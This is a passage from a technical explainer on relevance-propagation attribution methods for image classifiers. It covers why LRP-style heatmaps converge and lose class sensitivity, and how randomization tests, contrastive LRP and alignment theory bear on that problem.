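The theorem describes an infinite product of matrices, while VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights. To estimate how quickly such a product converges, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Products of non-negative matrices with half their entries at zero converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. However, the simulation reduced each convolution to a single image position, so it doesn't show how quickly relevance mixes across the image.

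The shares change with the activations, so the map still differs from one photograph to the next. It can outline objects clearly while containing almost no information about the class being explained, so the problem is easy to miss, especially since the standard test images usually contain only one kind of object, as Sixt and colleagues point out.

### Tests of the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and DeepLIFT. They also tested guided backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad, which filter the gradient during the backward pass, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use estimates of the signal in the data. They ran these methods on a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images for each network.

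Their main measure, cosine similarity convergence, replaces an upper layer's relevance with two random lists of numbers and propagates both downward. At each layer, it computes the cosine of the angle between the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In the two-neuron example, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.84 after one layer and 0.99999 after five.

All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged to a cosine of at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the z+ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, so some negative shares don't necessarily prevent convergence. Using α = 5 and β = 4 made the maps noisier.

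In convolutional layers, the cosine was computed separately at each image position. A value near 1 therefore means that the starting relevance hardly affects how the relevance at one position divides among the channels. The amount of relevance at each position could still depend on the class, so a high cosine doesn't prove that the heatmaps are the same.

Two other tests compared whole heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. In one, Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

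Sixt and colleagues also used a randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down. This changes the network's predictions, so the explanation should change too. For the converging methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and new maps stayed close to 1 even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues treated a map with all its signs reversed as unchanged, because a random output layer can turn a positive score negative and reverse the whole z+ map.

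LRP-0 doesn't converge in this way because it is equivalent to Gradient×Input on these networks, and the gradient doesn't converge this way either. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. This strongly supports their explanation, because the modified method differed only in how it mixed the two signs.

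Gu and colleagues instead argued that the maps are similar because the same ReLU neurons are active and max-pooling selects the same inputs for every class, so relevance always reaches the same pixels. But LRP-0 passes relevance through those same neurons and inputs, and its maps do change with the class. The shared activations may contribute to the similarity, but they can't explain it alone.

### The top two classes on VGG-16

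In the more recent *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri explained both the class that VGG-16 predicted and the runner-up for 50 photographs. They ranked the pixels by absolute relevance for each class and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 1.00 for the z+ rule, the repaired LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, the activity-dependent weights and both Sinkhorn rules, compared with 0.76 for LRP-0.

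The second-highest-scoring class often resembles the top class, so a correct explanation might highlight nearly the same pixels for both. Taking absolute values also hides when a pixel supports one class and opposes the other. Both points make the correlations of 1.00 less worrying, but they apply equally to LRP-0, which still distinguished the classes better.

Some of the variation between LRP-0's maps for different classes may be the same pixel-to-pixel noise that appears in each map, so its lower correlation doesn't show that the differences are meaningful. On this network, the only rule that clearly responded to the class also had the lowest faithfulness score.

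### Signed rules in the upper layers

Composites are meant to avoid this trade-off by using LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output and a rule that favours positive contributions in lower layers. The signed rules preserve the differences between classes in the upper layers, but the lower layers can still average them out. In the two-neuron example, if signed rules in the top two of five layers keep the difference at 1, the remaining three layers still reduce it to 0.027.

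Sixt and colleagues tested a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps now changed when they randomized the upper layers. The change mostly strengthened or weakened whole regions, while the details within each region stayed the same.

This partial success is enough for some purposes. If a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the user needs the explanation to strengthen one region and weaken the other. Such a shift is consistent with the better class separation that Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported for composites, but it probably wouldn't show which details of a dog's face distinguish two similar breeds.

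The composite didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. The signed rule covers little of this network's depth because there is only one fully connected layer. The last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3-by-3 convolutions can mix relevance across the whole image.

### Subtracting a second explanation

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts an explanation of the opposite concept, such as "not zebra":

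R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

CLRP has two versions, which construct the opposite of the zebra class differently. CLRP1 divides the zebra score equally among all the other classes before propagating it. CLRP2 starts at the zebra neuron but reverses the sign of every weight in the last layer. The explanations for the zebra class and its opposite distribute the same total, so subtracting one from the other cancels their shared relevance without any rescaling. On photographs with zebras and elephants, the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal that matched the class.

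In the two-neuron example, subtracting the second class's relevance from the first's after five layers leaves about 0.0024 for the first input and −0.0024 for the second. The formula sets the negative value to zero, so only the first input remains, or only the second if we explain the second class instead. The subtraction makes the explanation depend on the class again, but the remainder is 0.24% of the original score. A heatmap scaled to its largest value would make this remainder look as strong as the full explanation.

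Sixt and colleagues object that contrastive LRP does not stop the maps for different classes from converging. If the zebra and elephant maps differed only by rounding error, subtracting one from the other would leave nothing useful. The subtracted map also explains the difference between the two classes rather than the zebra score. Pixels that support both classes equally disappear, even if the zebra score depends on them, and the map no longer adds up to that score.

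Gu and colleagues measured the benefit on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In each image, they found the most relevant pixel for the correct class, replaced the 9-by-9 patch around it with average pixel values and recorded how much the class's activation fell.

| Fall in activation | Random position | LRP | CLRP1 | CLRP2 | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
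| VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP improved on LRP in both networks, though only slightly on VGG-16. But guided backpropagation, which Gu and colleagues describe as insensitive to the class, did best on VGG-16. A method can do well on this test by finding the main object when an image has only one, so the photographs with two animals are better evidence for contrastive LRP. In a separate test, the most relevant areas of the contrastive maps fell within the object's bounding box more often than those of the LRP maps.

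### What randomization tests can show

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question the randomization test itself. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomized the weights, but clearly better in tests that blurred the most relevant parts of the image.

Their first criticism concerns SSIM. For two maps A and B, it is

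SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) · (2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ is the mean of a map over a small patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C1 and C2 are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero when C2 is small. A method that produced new random noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. An erratic gradient also lowers the SSIM, so a low SSIM doesn't prove that a method reflects the network better.

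Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should change only partly, because the test leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the grass relevant. Strongly active neurons are also likely to remain important under random weights. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and contributes positively to a neuron above, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

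Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of its relevance passed through the skip connection. The stable explanation is correct here because the network's output also changed little.

These arguments make it unreasonable to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a check of whether randomization affects the explanation at all. Their criticism doesn't refute the rank-one argument, which is about matrices and doesn't depend on randomizing the network. Noise in the gradient also doesn't explain why z+ maps for two different classes are almost identical. Active features shared by the two classes may account for some of that similarity, but the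 averaging in the lower layers would remove differences even between classes that share no active features.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) later proposed an explanation for what the common map looks like. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, they argue that the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and RectGrad all tend to reproduce the input, which they measure by the cosine between the heatmap and the image.

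A ReLU neuron is active only if its weight vector points partly in the direction of the input. With many random neurons, the components of these vectors perpendicular to the input cancel, so their sum points along the input. The ordinary gradient adds some of the vectors and subtracts others, which destroys this alignment, while methods that filter out negative terms mostly add them. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a random network with one sufficiently large hidden layer, the filtered result is approximately proportional to the input. This explains why the maps these methods produce barely change when the weights are randomized.

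*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) had already traced the clear but less class-sensitive maps of guided backpropagation to its extra ReLU in the backward pass and to the local connections of convolutional networks. Zheng and colleagues extend this idea to LRP and regard it as a rival to the rank-one account. The two seem compatible, since one explains why the maps for different classes agree and the other explains what they agree on.

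The alignment proof supports LRP less strongly than it supports guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues fit the z+ rule into their framework by ignoring its normalization, because software rescales heatmaps before displaying them. But the exact rule uses a different factor at each neuron, such as 3/4 for h1 and 1/3 for h2 in the small network, and rescaling the finished map can't make up for leaving these factors out. Zheng and colleagues interpret the map as the input information that the network uses, not as a score for each pixel. Under this interpretation, a z+ map can help a user see which parts of a photograph the network responds to, but not why "zebra" scored higher than "elephant".
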